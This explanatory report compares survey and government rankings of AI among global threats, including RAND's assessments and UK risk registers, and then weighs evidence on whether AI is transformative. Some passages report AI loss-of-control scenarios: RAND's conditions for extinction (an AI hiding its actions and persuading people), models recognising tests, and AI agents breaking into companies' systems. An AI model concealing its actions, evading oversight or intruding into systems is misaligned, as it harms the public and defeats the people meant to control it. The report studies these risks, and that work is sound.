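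Those rankings appear in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January 2026. The Forum surveyed its network between 12 August and 22 September 2025. It used 1,302 of the 1,564 responses, after removing duplicates and those completed in less than two minutes. Only 38% of the respondents worked in business, while 24% were academics, 13% came from civil society, 10% from governments and 10% from international organisations. More than half lived in Europe or North America.

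The respondents saw a list of 33 global risks and answered three main questions about them:

- Which one risk is most likely to present a crisis on a global scale in 2026?
- How severe is the likely impact of each risk over the next two years, from 1 (low) to 7 (high)?
- How severe is it over the next ten years, on the same scale?

The Forum ranks the 2026 answers by number of votes and the severity answers by average score.

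| Risk | Share naming it as the likeliest crisis in 2026 | Severity rank, two years | Severity rank, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation, such as tariffs and sanctions | 18% | 1st | 19th |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 7% | 2nd | 4th |
| Extreme weather events | 8% | 4th | 1st |
| Cyber insecurity | 3% | 6th | 8th |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 2% | 24th | 3rd |
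| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 1% | 26th | 2nd |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 4% | 30th | 5th |
| Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | under 1% | 33rd | 25th |

AI rose 25 places between the two horizons, more than any other risk. Both scores come from the same survey, so the rise is not evidence of growing alarm. Compared with the previous year's survey, AI moved up only one place in the ten-year ranking. Biodiversity loss rose almost as far between the horizons, by 24 places, and its severity score worsened more than any other risk's. "Frontier technologies", which include biotechnology, quantum computing and geoengineering, stayed fairly low on both lists.

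### Severity is not probability

The 4% is the share of respondents who named AI, about 50 people, not the chance they gave it of causing a crisis. The severity scores aren't probabilities either, since someone can give a risk a 7 and still think it improbable. But respondents probably mix severity with probability, because a disaster they don't expect before 2028 has little "likely impact" by then. The World Economic Forum seems to read the answers this way, since it suggests that AI ranked 30th because respondents consider its harms still fairly distant, or count them as part of more immediate risks such as war and misinformation.

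The scale also stops at 7, so respondents who fear extinction from AI can't say that it would be thousands of times worse than rising prices. Suppose that 10 out of 100 respondents fear extinction and give AI a 7, the other 90 give it a 3, and all 100 give inflation a 4. Inflation then ranks above AI, with an average of 4 against 3.4. If the same 100 people each had to name the most likely crisis, AI could get ten votes and inflation none. Something like this may explain why AI came 8th in the vote about 2026 but 30th for severity over two years.

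The longer of the Forum's two horizons ends in 2036, while Ord's estimates cover a century. A respondent who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s could reasonably give it a low score on both of the Forum's questions. A high score also doesn't imply a fear of extinction. The Forum defines the AI risk as negative consequences for "individuals, businesses, ecosystems and/or economies", and its chapter on the long-term danger covers labour markets, society and military uses. Respondents were also less pessimistic about technology than about other kinds of risk, with 32% expecting a calm or stable technological outlook over two years and 18% over ten.

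### How the list affects AI's rank

The World Economic Forum's risk report had no separate entry for AI for most of its history, although its 2012 list had one for nanotechnology. In 2015, AI was only an example in an entry on the misuse of technologies, alongside 3D printing, geoengineering and synthetic biology. In 2022, a general entry for "adverse tech advances" ranked eighth among risks over the next ten years, according to the Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026). The Forum has listed AI separately since 2024.

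Separating AI from quantum computing and geoengineering probably raised its rank, since few respondents worry much about those. Listing misinformation and cyber insecurity separately tends to lower it, because AI contributes to both. If every vote for those two entries in the 2026 question had gone to AI, its share would have been 14%, level with armed conflict in second place. That is an upper limit, because people also spread misinformation and break into computers without AI.

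Respondents do not have to choose between entries when scoring severity, but the way the Forum divides risks into entries can still affect the score for AI. The Forum's unemployment entry explicitly includes jobs lost to automation, which was Roubini's main worry about AI. A respondent who has already counted lost jobs there, and fake videos under misinformation, has fewer harms left to count under AI.

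The list also splits other threats across entries. An engineered pandemic could belong under infectious diseases, frontier technologies, or an entry that combines biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The weapons entry received 1% of the votes for 2026 and missed the top ten on both horizons, although respondents under 30 ranked it tenth over ten years. Because nuclear war has no separate rank, the survey can't be compared with the tournament. Superforecasters there thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100.

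The Forum's list has no entry for climate change. The Forum treats it as a "structural force" that influences many risks, and spreads its effects over several entries. If extreme weather, biodiversity loss and changes to Earth systems had been combined into one entry in first place, AI would have come third instead of fifth in the ten-year ranking.

### Executives and insurers

The Forum surveys business leaders separately. Between March and June 2025, more than 11,000 leaders in 116 economies chose the five risks most likely to threaten their own country over the next two years. Many of the top-ranked risks were economic. Canadian executives, for example, ranked an economic downturn first and inflation second. AI ranked fifth in Belgium, behind a downturn, unemployment, declining health and inadequate public services.

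AI ranked much higher in a survey that the French insurer AXA published in October 2026 with the polling company Ipsos. L'ADN's *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années* (2026) reports that 4,345 experts and 24,000 members of the public each ranked their top five of twenty risks by potential impact over the next five to ten years. "AI and big data" rose from fourth to first among the experts and from seventh to second among the public.

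The experts are a narrow group, since 89% of them came from AXA. AXA had also changed the panel and the list of risks since the previous year, so it is hard to say how much of the rise reflects experts changing their minds. Earlier, in 2023, AI had jumped from fourteenth to fourth among AXA's experts, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and then stayed there for three years.

AI came first in AXA's survey and fifth in the Forum's, although AXA's horizon is close to the Forum's longer one. AXA's respondents answered about nine months later, in May and June 2026, and may have become more worried by then. The lists of risks also differ. AXA's experts could express their concern about the climate through a single entry, and AXA combined AI with big data, which brings in privacy worries that have little to do with advanced AI.

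According to Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026), 34% of both experts and the public cited human rights, bias and the misuse of data as reasons for concern about AI. Jobs came next, at 28% of experts and 30% of the public, followed by the difficulty of explaining an AI system's decisions. The concerns behind AXA's first-place ranking for AI are therefore different from the threat that Ord ranked first.

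Every age group of the public still ranked climate change first. The difference from the experts seems to come more from their views on the climate than on AI. Similar shares said they felt vulnerable to AI in daily life (67% of the public and 65% of the experts), but more of the public felt vulnerable to climate change (76% against 63%). Unlike either group as a whole, experts in Europe ranked geopolitical instability first, ahead of climate change and AI.

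Only 9% of the experts who chose AI as a leading risk thought the authorities were well prepared for it, and in Europe only 3% did. The public was more trusting, especially the young. Among those under 35, 37% thought the authorities were prepared, compared with 21% of those over 55.

### What the public fears

Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that Americans ranked AI "harming the political process" third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh in Chapman University's 2026 survey of fears, both above climate change. The fear that AI will replace people at work ranked just below climate change.

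In the percentages published by the Bengali-language magazine Kishor Alo (2026), only about two points separate third place from seventh. Harm to politics frightened 51.9% of respondents and harm to the economy 49.7%. Corrupt officials came first at 61.1%, ahead of world war at 58.0% and biological warfare at 48.2%, which suggests that people were not ranking threats by how much damage they could do. Chapman's researchers first asked about AI and politics in 2026, so its arrival in the top ten doesn't show that the fear has grown.

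Among people who used AI at least once a week, 46% were afraid of its effect on politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it. Using AI may reassure people, or people who are already relaxed about it may be more willing to use it.

Pew Research Center's *International Opinion on Global Threats* (2025), a survey of 25 countries, found the most concern about false information, the world economy and terrorism, followed by climate change and infectious diseases. AI was not one of the options, so the survey doesn't show how the public ranks it against these threats. Worry about AI may partly explain, however, why seven in ten Americans called false information online a major threat.

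RAND's *U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* uses a list much closer to those of philosophers and forecasters. It covers the same six threats, from AI to supervolcanoes, that Willis and colleagues assessed for Congress, so readers can compare public and expert views of each. The expert view is weak for AI, because Willis and colleagues found the uncertainty too great to judge confidently how much the risk was changing.

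Polls about extinction show most clearly that AI's standing depends on how the question is asked. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults for the single most likely cause of extinction, and 4% chose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. Rethink Priorities (2024) later described another 2023 poll, in which the polling company YouGov let people choose up to three causes. About 17% chose AI, 55% nuclear war and 38% climate change. People therefore chose nuclear war about ten times as often as AI when they had one choice, and about three times as often when they could choose up to three. Many people apparently considered AI a plausible cause of extinction but not the most likely one.

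YouGov also found that 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, fewer than were concerned about several specific causes of it, including AI. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because anyone who fears that AI will end humanity also fears the end of humanity. Naming a cause seems to make extinction easier to imagine, so people will tend to report more fear of extinction when a poll mentions AI.

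A more recent poll found considerable fear of AI. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* reports a September 2026 Politico survey in which 17% of Americans chose the strongest answer, that AI would "almost certainly" destroy humanity. Another 20% saw a significant risk, and 7% saw none. These figures don't show whether Americans fear AI more than nuclear war.

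Pollsters can avoid some of the confusion by asking about likelihood and harm separately. In a survey by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, Americans rated a failure of global or regional governance slightly less likely than a failure to address climate change (55% against 56%) but gave it a higher score for impact (2.46 against 2.25). A single question about which was the bigger threat would have hidden that difference. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) applied the same method to 18 AI scenarios and found that American voters considered the existential ones more likely than AI experts did. In the tournament study, however, the public's initial median was slightly below that of the AI specialists, so which group gives higher estimates may depend on which experts take part.

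Measuring public belief can help predict which policies people will support. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* points out that people may reject the measures experts recommend when the public and experts disagree about a threat. But even an accurate measure of public belief is not evidence about how dangerous AI is, because most respondents have no special knowledge of it.

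People may also consider a danger real without wanting to do much about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of AI messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and warnings about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. The paper argues that campaigns about everyday harms could create political demand for measures against AI risks more broadly. That would work for measures that address both kinds of harm, such as safety tests before release, but a law that only protected jobs would do little to restrain a misaligned system.

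## How governments and official assessments place AI

Unlike survey respondents, officials who assess a global threat usually have to decide who will prepare for it and how to fund that work. The most detailed official comparison of AI with other global threats is the RAND study that Congress required under the 2022 Act. Willis and colleagues wrote it for the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, using existing unclassified research. For each of six threats, they assessed the causes of the risk, its likelihood and severity, the quality of the evidence, whether the risk will change over the next ten years, and what could be done about it.

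| Threat | Likelihood | Evidence | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |
| Asteroids and comets | A 300-metre object about every 100,000 years; a three-kilometre one about every 10 million | Geological record and astronomical observations | Steady or falling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Rising |
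| Climate change | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Rising |
| Pandemics | Human behaviour is making them more likely | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory leaks and engineered pathogens | Rising |
| Supervolcanoes | About once every 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen; the record is incomplete | Steady or falling |

The study measures four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and "reduced human capability", which includes people's loss of control over their surroundings. Willis and colleagues wanted to include disasters that kill relatively few people but stop civil society from functioning. They listed "human disempowerment" among the outcomes for AI.

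Willis and colleagues treated AI both as a hazard in itself and as a route to other hazards. The first consequence they listed was that AI amplifies the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They added that it could destabilise governments, economies and critical infrastructure. One of their charts plots "AI's effects on existing risks" separately from "unaligned artificial general intelligence". The overlap between AI and pandemics doesn't lead to double counting, because the study never adds the threats together. A bigger difficulty is that they focused on the direct effects of each threat. That approach suits asteroids better than AI, because AI may do much of its damage through other threats.

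They also introduced the idea of net risk, which is what remains of a technology's risk after subtracting its benefits and the effect of any precautions. Unlike an asteroid, AI has benefits, so even a perfect estimate of the harm it could cause would not settle how much of that harm to accept.

### Why RAND did not centre on probabilities

Congress had asked for estimates of likelihood where these were feasible and credible. Willis and colleagues gave some but explained why they had not built the study around them. The evidence is thin for most of the threats, and AI is entirely new. They doubted that experts' best guesses would help much with such a poorly understood threat. They also thought the six threats came from such different processes that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

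Instead they traced how each threat could lead to harm. In their example, a severe solar storm, people could insulate the electricity grid, switch it off when a warning came, keep spare transformers, or store enough food to last until the power returned. Officials can identify all these measures without knowing the chance of a storm. The approach also shows which steps scientists understand well and which they are guessing at.

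Willis and colleagues warned that low confidence is not the same as low probability. If researchers have low confidence in their account of how an AI catastrophe might unfold, the account could easily change, and the danger could be larger or smaller than they thought.

These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure for AI. But an official with one budget and six threats still has to divide the money, and any division implies some view of the odds. If a study gives no estimate, each reader has to supply one. The omission may also make AI look less serious than it is, because a risk described as "deeply uncertain" is easier to put aside than one with a frequency that sounds well established, such as "every 100,000 years".

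### Could AI cause extinction?

In 2025 a smaller RAND team published a study of a question the earlier assessment had left open. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, were sceptical of forecasts that put the chance of extinction from AI at up to 10% by 2100. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed. They asked only whether an AI system could cause human extinction if it tried, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors as extinction.

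The team examined three threats that an AI system might exploit.

- **Nuclear war** would be a cataclysm but would probably leave survivors, even if every existing warhead exploded. This agrees with Ord's reason for ranking it low as an existential risk.
- **Engineered pathogens** were a plausible route to extinction. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves.
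- **Climate change** of the ordinary kind would leave some habitable places. Deliberate, large-scale production of much stronger greenhouse gases might not.

Vermeer's team concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about but not impossible, and that it could not happen by accident in any of these scenarios. An AI system would have to meet four conditions:

1. It adopts extinction as an objective.
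2. It gains control of the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It persuades people to help, and hides what it is doing for long enough.
4. It can keep operating without human support, since it would have to continue after society began to collapse.

The chance that all four necessary conditions are met depends partly on whether they tend to occur together. If each has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance of all four is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%. But a system capable enough to take over factories would probably also be good at persuasion and at running without people. If the first condition has a 30% chance and each of the others has an 80% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance of all four is about 15%. These figures are illustrative and don't come from the study. Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could build a system with all four capabilities,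 perhaps without meaning to.

All three scenarios involve known dangers, so the study provides little evidence about weapons not yet invented. It also leaves out permanent loss of control, which Willis and colleagues had included. It is better evidence about how hard it would be to cause extinction than about where AI belongs among global threats.

Vermeer opposed shutting down AI development, because people care a great deal about its likely benefits. He recommended fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the strongest greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics, and research on AI safety. The first three would reduce the risk of extinction whether or not AI was involved.

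### Acute and chronic risks in Britain

The British government classifies AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), the first of its kind, lists AI as one of 26 such risks, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Ministers plan another analysis before the end of the current Parliament. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published that July, covers acute risks, which are separate events that need an emergency response, such as floods or terrorist attacks.

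The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials score acute risks. For each risk, they describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes, and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. They assess malicious threats over two years, because these can change quickly, and other acute risks over five.

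A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen and a failure of the water supply each have the highest impact score and a 5–25% chance of happening. A nuclear miscalculation between countries other than Britain and its allies scores 4 for impact, one step lower, and has a 1–5% chance. The register measures harm to Britain and its interests, so its order can't be used as a global ranking.

AI has no entry of its own in the register because officials classify it as a long-term challenge instead of an event, not because its probability is too low. Ord's 10% risk over a century, spread evenly, comes to about 0.2% in two years or 0.5% in five, roughly the second-lowest of the register's five likelihood bands. The superforecasters' much smaller figure would fall in the lowest band, below 0.2%, but the register has an entry in that band too.

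The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* describes scores for likelihood and impact as poorly suited to widespread, lasting problems. It draws on a review of published evidence, workshops about possible futures and a map of the links between risks. Its entry on AI covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and a possible arms race. The entry links AI to two acute risks, cyber attacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The closest it comes to loss of control is a remark that advances in AI could outpace safety measures.

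AI still affects the National Risk Register, mainly because it can raise the scores of other threats. Officials responsible for an acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, might make it worse. In the 2026 edition, the government added cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water and police systems. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* links these additions to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties.

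In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), that the science department keeps a separate AI risk register that already includes such scenarios. The additions the government described in July did not include loss of control.

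### Scenarios, surveys and a report on AI alone

Other official exercises do not use scores. *Global Trends 2040*, published by the US National Intelligence Council in 2021, describes five possible worlds about twenty years ahead. It discusses AI mainly as a technology that will change jobs, economies and warfare. A short passage on existential risks lists runaway AI with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war, without ranking them. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence announced she was closing the office that produced the series, which puts later editions in doubt.

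Scenarios let governments plan for AI without agreeing on how likely each outcome is. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* describes the British scenarios for 2030, which range from a "slow burn" to a take-off. Officials hoped departments would use them as a shared starting point for long-term plans. In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a research institute, ran a similar exercise with the government's Privy Council Office in 2025. The institute's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments act immediately on the most difficult scenarios because they are becoming more plausible and may arrive soon. But AI scenarios can't show that AI matters more than a pandemic unless there are comparable scenarios for pandemics.

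The United Nations' *Global Risk Report* (2025) surveyed more than 1,100 people in 136 countries about 28 risks, asking how important each risk was and how well prepared international institutions were for it. The question about preparedness is useful because a moderately important threat may deserve attention first if nobody is ready for it. But the answers are still opinions, and they depend on how the survey divides up the risks, as they do in the World Economic Forum's survey.

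The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but does not compare AI with other threats. Systemic risks are harms that arise from AI's wide use across society. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, explains that malfunctions range from false information and faulty code to a hypothetical loss of control, in which one or more systems operate beyond anyone's control.

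According to AI Governance Tracker's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current systems lacked the abilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. It also found that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. This is a reason to be careful with reassuring test results, but it isn't enough to decide whether a finance ministry should spend its next million dollars on AI safety or on vaccines.

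### Who owns the risk, and who pays

In Britain, how a risk is classified determines who is responsible for it and what they must do. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) explains that each acute risk has a lead government department, which must assess the risk over the next two to five years and ensure arrangements exist for planning, response and recovery. The government uses these assessments to write plans for emergencies such as floods, pandemics and armed conflict.

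Pandemics show what an entry in a register can achieve and why it isn't enough. The government has held its largest ever national pandemic exercise and has a biological security strategy that runs to 2030. But before Covid-19, official plans depended on a worst-case scenario that assumed influenza. That scenario turned out to be too narrow, and officials have since widened it to include all five routes by which a disease can spread.

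AI also has a department responsible for it, the science department, but the preparations look different. When asked how the government coordinated preparations for a loss of control, the science minister, Kanishka Narayan, described research in a written answer (*Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan 2026). The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced systems, was studying whether models could evade human control. It was also supporting a fund of up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. Narayan did not mention an emergency plan. He said the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps.

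By October 2026 the UK government had promised to prepare better for serious incidents involving autonomous AI, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that the promises included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligations for developers.

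The American study shows a similar gap. Willis and colleagues listed ways to respond to and recover from threats, such as evacuations for an asteroid and stores of food and medicine for a nuclear war. For AI they wrote "not applicable", because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain. They did list ways to make an AI disaster less likely, including human oversight of high-risk decisions, the ability to withdraw a system that misbehaves, and a pause in development until safety rules exist. They recommended that governments write plans for threats with adequate evidence and fund research where the evidence is poor. Under this advice, AI funding would go first to researchers, and emergency planners might wait a long time for a scenario to practise.

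Budgets don't always match classifications, because political leaders can fund work on a threat that isn't in a risk register. AI is missing from Britain's list of acute risks, yet *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, a November 2026 Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute receives about eight times as much as its American counterpart, which gets about $10 million a year.

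### The argument over leaving AI out

AI first appeared in the British register in 2023, as a chronic risk with implications for acute ones. Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023) reports that Darren Jones, then an opposition politician, complained that the register "barely mentioned" AI and that ministers did not know what to do. The 2026 edition, which Jones presented to Parliament as a minister, still classified AI as a chronic risk.

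Professional Security, a trade magazine, had also regretted that an earlier edition left out AI and the other chronic risks despite their seriousness. The short periods add to the problem because they exclude a danger that officials expect in eight years, even if preparing for it would take six. The reasonable worst case also excludes highly unlikely extremes, which may account for most of the possible deaths from AI.

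The Cabinet Office explained in 2023 that it had left chronic risks out of the register to keep it usable for the people who respond to emergencies, and that such risks needed a separate process. A hospital manager can prepare for a week without power much more easily than for "the impact of AI". The government treats climate change the same way. When a member of Parliament asked about climate tipping points, Jarvis (2025) replied in *Climate Change*, another written answer, that the register covers discrete emergencies likely within two to five years. It lists heatwaves and floods but not climate change itself.

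That comparison suggests that officials could leave AI in general among the chronic risks and give particular AI disasters their own entries, as they do with heatwaves. An AI agent shutting down a payment system would be as much an event as a power cut. In Australia, 64 experts have applied the British method to five AI threats, including unreliable actions by AI agents. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) reports that they found existing precautions inadequate. Their work shows that the method can be applied to AI threats, though it doesn't prove that the scores were right.

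The British government also prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as the loss of water or electricity. Those preparations would help if AI caused an ordinary breakdown, but would probably help less against a system that could anticipate the response and work around it. This is one reason to practise for loss of control separately.

The United States also lacks clear criteria for choosing threats. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review written for the UN's disaster-risk office, found that it remained unclear how the examples in the 2022 Act were chosen. Those examples do not name AI.

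A government's formal classification may also differ from its leaders' priorities. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that AI was at a "tipping point". The AI Security Institute believed, but was not certain, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that he called for an urgent international agreement to keep humans in control, and planned to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. His government's register, then four months old, still had no entry for loss of human control over AI. The United States had produced the more detailed assessment, but President Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

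## Whether advanced AI should count as a transformative threat

British officials leave AI out of their risk register because they see it as a long-term challenge rather than an emergency. Whether they are right depends on two questions that people often confuse. One is whether AI is transformative, meaning it changes society about as much as farming or the steam engine did. The other is whether AI is a distinct threat or mainly makes pandemics, cyberattacks and wars more dangerous. AI could be transformative without being a distinct threat, or the reverse.

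### Definitions and tests

The usual definition comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he called AI transformative if it brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave three more specific conditions, any one of which would be enough:

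- AI systems can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI systems can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, unaided and for roughly what human workers would cost.
- AI-based surveillance, weapons or similar technology drives the transition directly.

Only the second condition is easy to test in advance, because the other two depend partly on what people later decide was the main cause of a transition.

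In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) noted that people use "transformative" for changes of very different sizes, and proposed three levels. All three require a practically irreversible change. "Narrowly transformative" AI changes one area of life, such as warfare or education. "Transformative" AI changes most important aspects of society, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI matches the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's definition corresponds to the highest level, so two people who disagree about whether AI is already transformative may only be using the word for different levels.

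Economists have a related concept, the general-purpose technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies*, defined it by three features: many sectors use it, it keeps improving, and it makes invention more productive in the industries that adopt it. Electricity and computers qualify. This standard is less demanding than Karnofsky's, since there have been many more general-purpose technologies than industrial revolutions.

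Nordhaus supplied the tests that are easiest to check against statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he asked whether cheap computing could make economic growth accelerate without limit. The answer depends mostly on how easily machines can replace workers. Leaving aside improvements in technology, the growth of output is roughly

(capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour)

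Suppose that hours of work stay constant and capital, including computers, grows by 10% a year. If capital's share of income is 47%, output grows by 4.7%. If machines replace workers easily, capital's share rises as machines accumulate, and at a share of 90% output grows by 9%. The extra output then pays for more machines. But if machines mostly need people to work with them, the shortage of workers limits growth and capital's share falls.

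If a singularity is approaching, productivity growth should therefore speed up and capital's share of income should rise. Wages should also grow faster, because each worker has more capital to work with, even though workers get a shrinking share of income. People should spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper. If they don't, the slower-growing parts of the economy come to dominate average growth. When Nordhaus applied his tests to American data, most failed, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

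### The evidence from 2026

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by the evaluation organisation METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a model should succeed half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long a model runs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

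Doubling every 3.6 months means roughly a tenfold increase each year. If that continued, the time horizon would grow from 27 hours to about 2,000 hours, a full working year, in 22 months, by the autumn of 2028. But a one-year horizon would not mean that AI could do anyone's job. METR says its tasks are self-contained, come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take a newcomer much longer than someone who already knows the project. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score.

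Models do worse when the work calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on mathematics or code because a computer can check the answers, but a choice of research direction is harder to check this way.

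Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. It varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

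These figures imply a much shorter horizon than METR's. OpenAI's agents succeeded about half the time on tasks of roughly three hours, a ninth of METR's 27 hours. A gap of this size is unsurprising because METR expected people with the right background to be up to ten times as fast as those it timed. The gap is wider when the work has to be reliable. Naam calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while extrapolations from benchmarks suggest tasks 33 to 41 times as long. He argued that the gap was also growing.

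Agents that succeed on half the tasks don't transform research. If agents finish 46% of the work with no human effort and people do the remaining 54% at the same speed as before, the same people get through 1/0.54, or about 1.9 times, as much work. Agents would have to finish 90% of the work to make people ten times as productive. The last few kinds of task that agents can't do therefore matter more than further gains on those they already do well.

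METR also looked directly for an acceleration at the AI company Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said they worked up to 12 times as fast.

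Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, though the analysis leaves open how much came from AI. METR, which saw the internal data, was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. A doubling would matter a great deal if it led to another, but one episode of acceleration can't show whether it will.

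Falling cost is the least disputed trend. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had earlier estimated a five- to tenfold annual fall, and the estimates it collected from other researchers ranged from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Even a threefold annual fall would be remarkable for most technologies. But cheaper success on a test makes little difference to a business whose work doesn't resemble the test. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave some of its own work to six models, including the two with the highest scores on its general index, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

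### Productivity and the verdict

American productivity figures look encouraging, though far from revolutionary. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the official figures for businesses outside farming. The 3.6% is one quarter's growth expressed as a yearly rate, and such figures fluctuate a lot. The 2.1% rise over the whole year, also reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, is a better guide. Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

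AI may explain some of that improvement, but the faster period began three years before ChatGPT, and 2.2% is close to the American average since 1947. Output per hour takes 32 years to double at that rate, and would take seven at the 10% a year that Jones and Roubini imagined.

| Test | Evidence | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technology: wide use | 24% of people in one survey used AI tools to find information, up from 11% in 2024 | Largely |
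| General-purpose technology: steady improvement | Longer tasks, rapidly falling cost | Yes |
| General-purpose technology: helps others to invent | 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using language models | Probably, but hard to measure |
| Narrowly transformative | OpenAI's researchers would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their agents for three months | Yes, in software and AI research |
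| Transformative, middle level | Use is broad, but the effects are uneven | Unclear |
| Radically transformative; Karnofsky's definition | People remain central even to AI research | No |
| Nordhaus: accelerating productivity | 2.2% a year, up from 1.5% | Not clearly |
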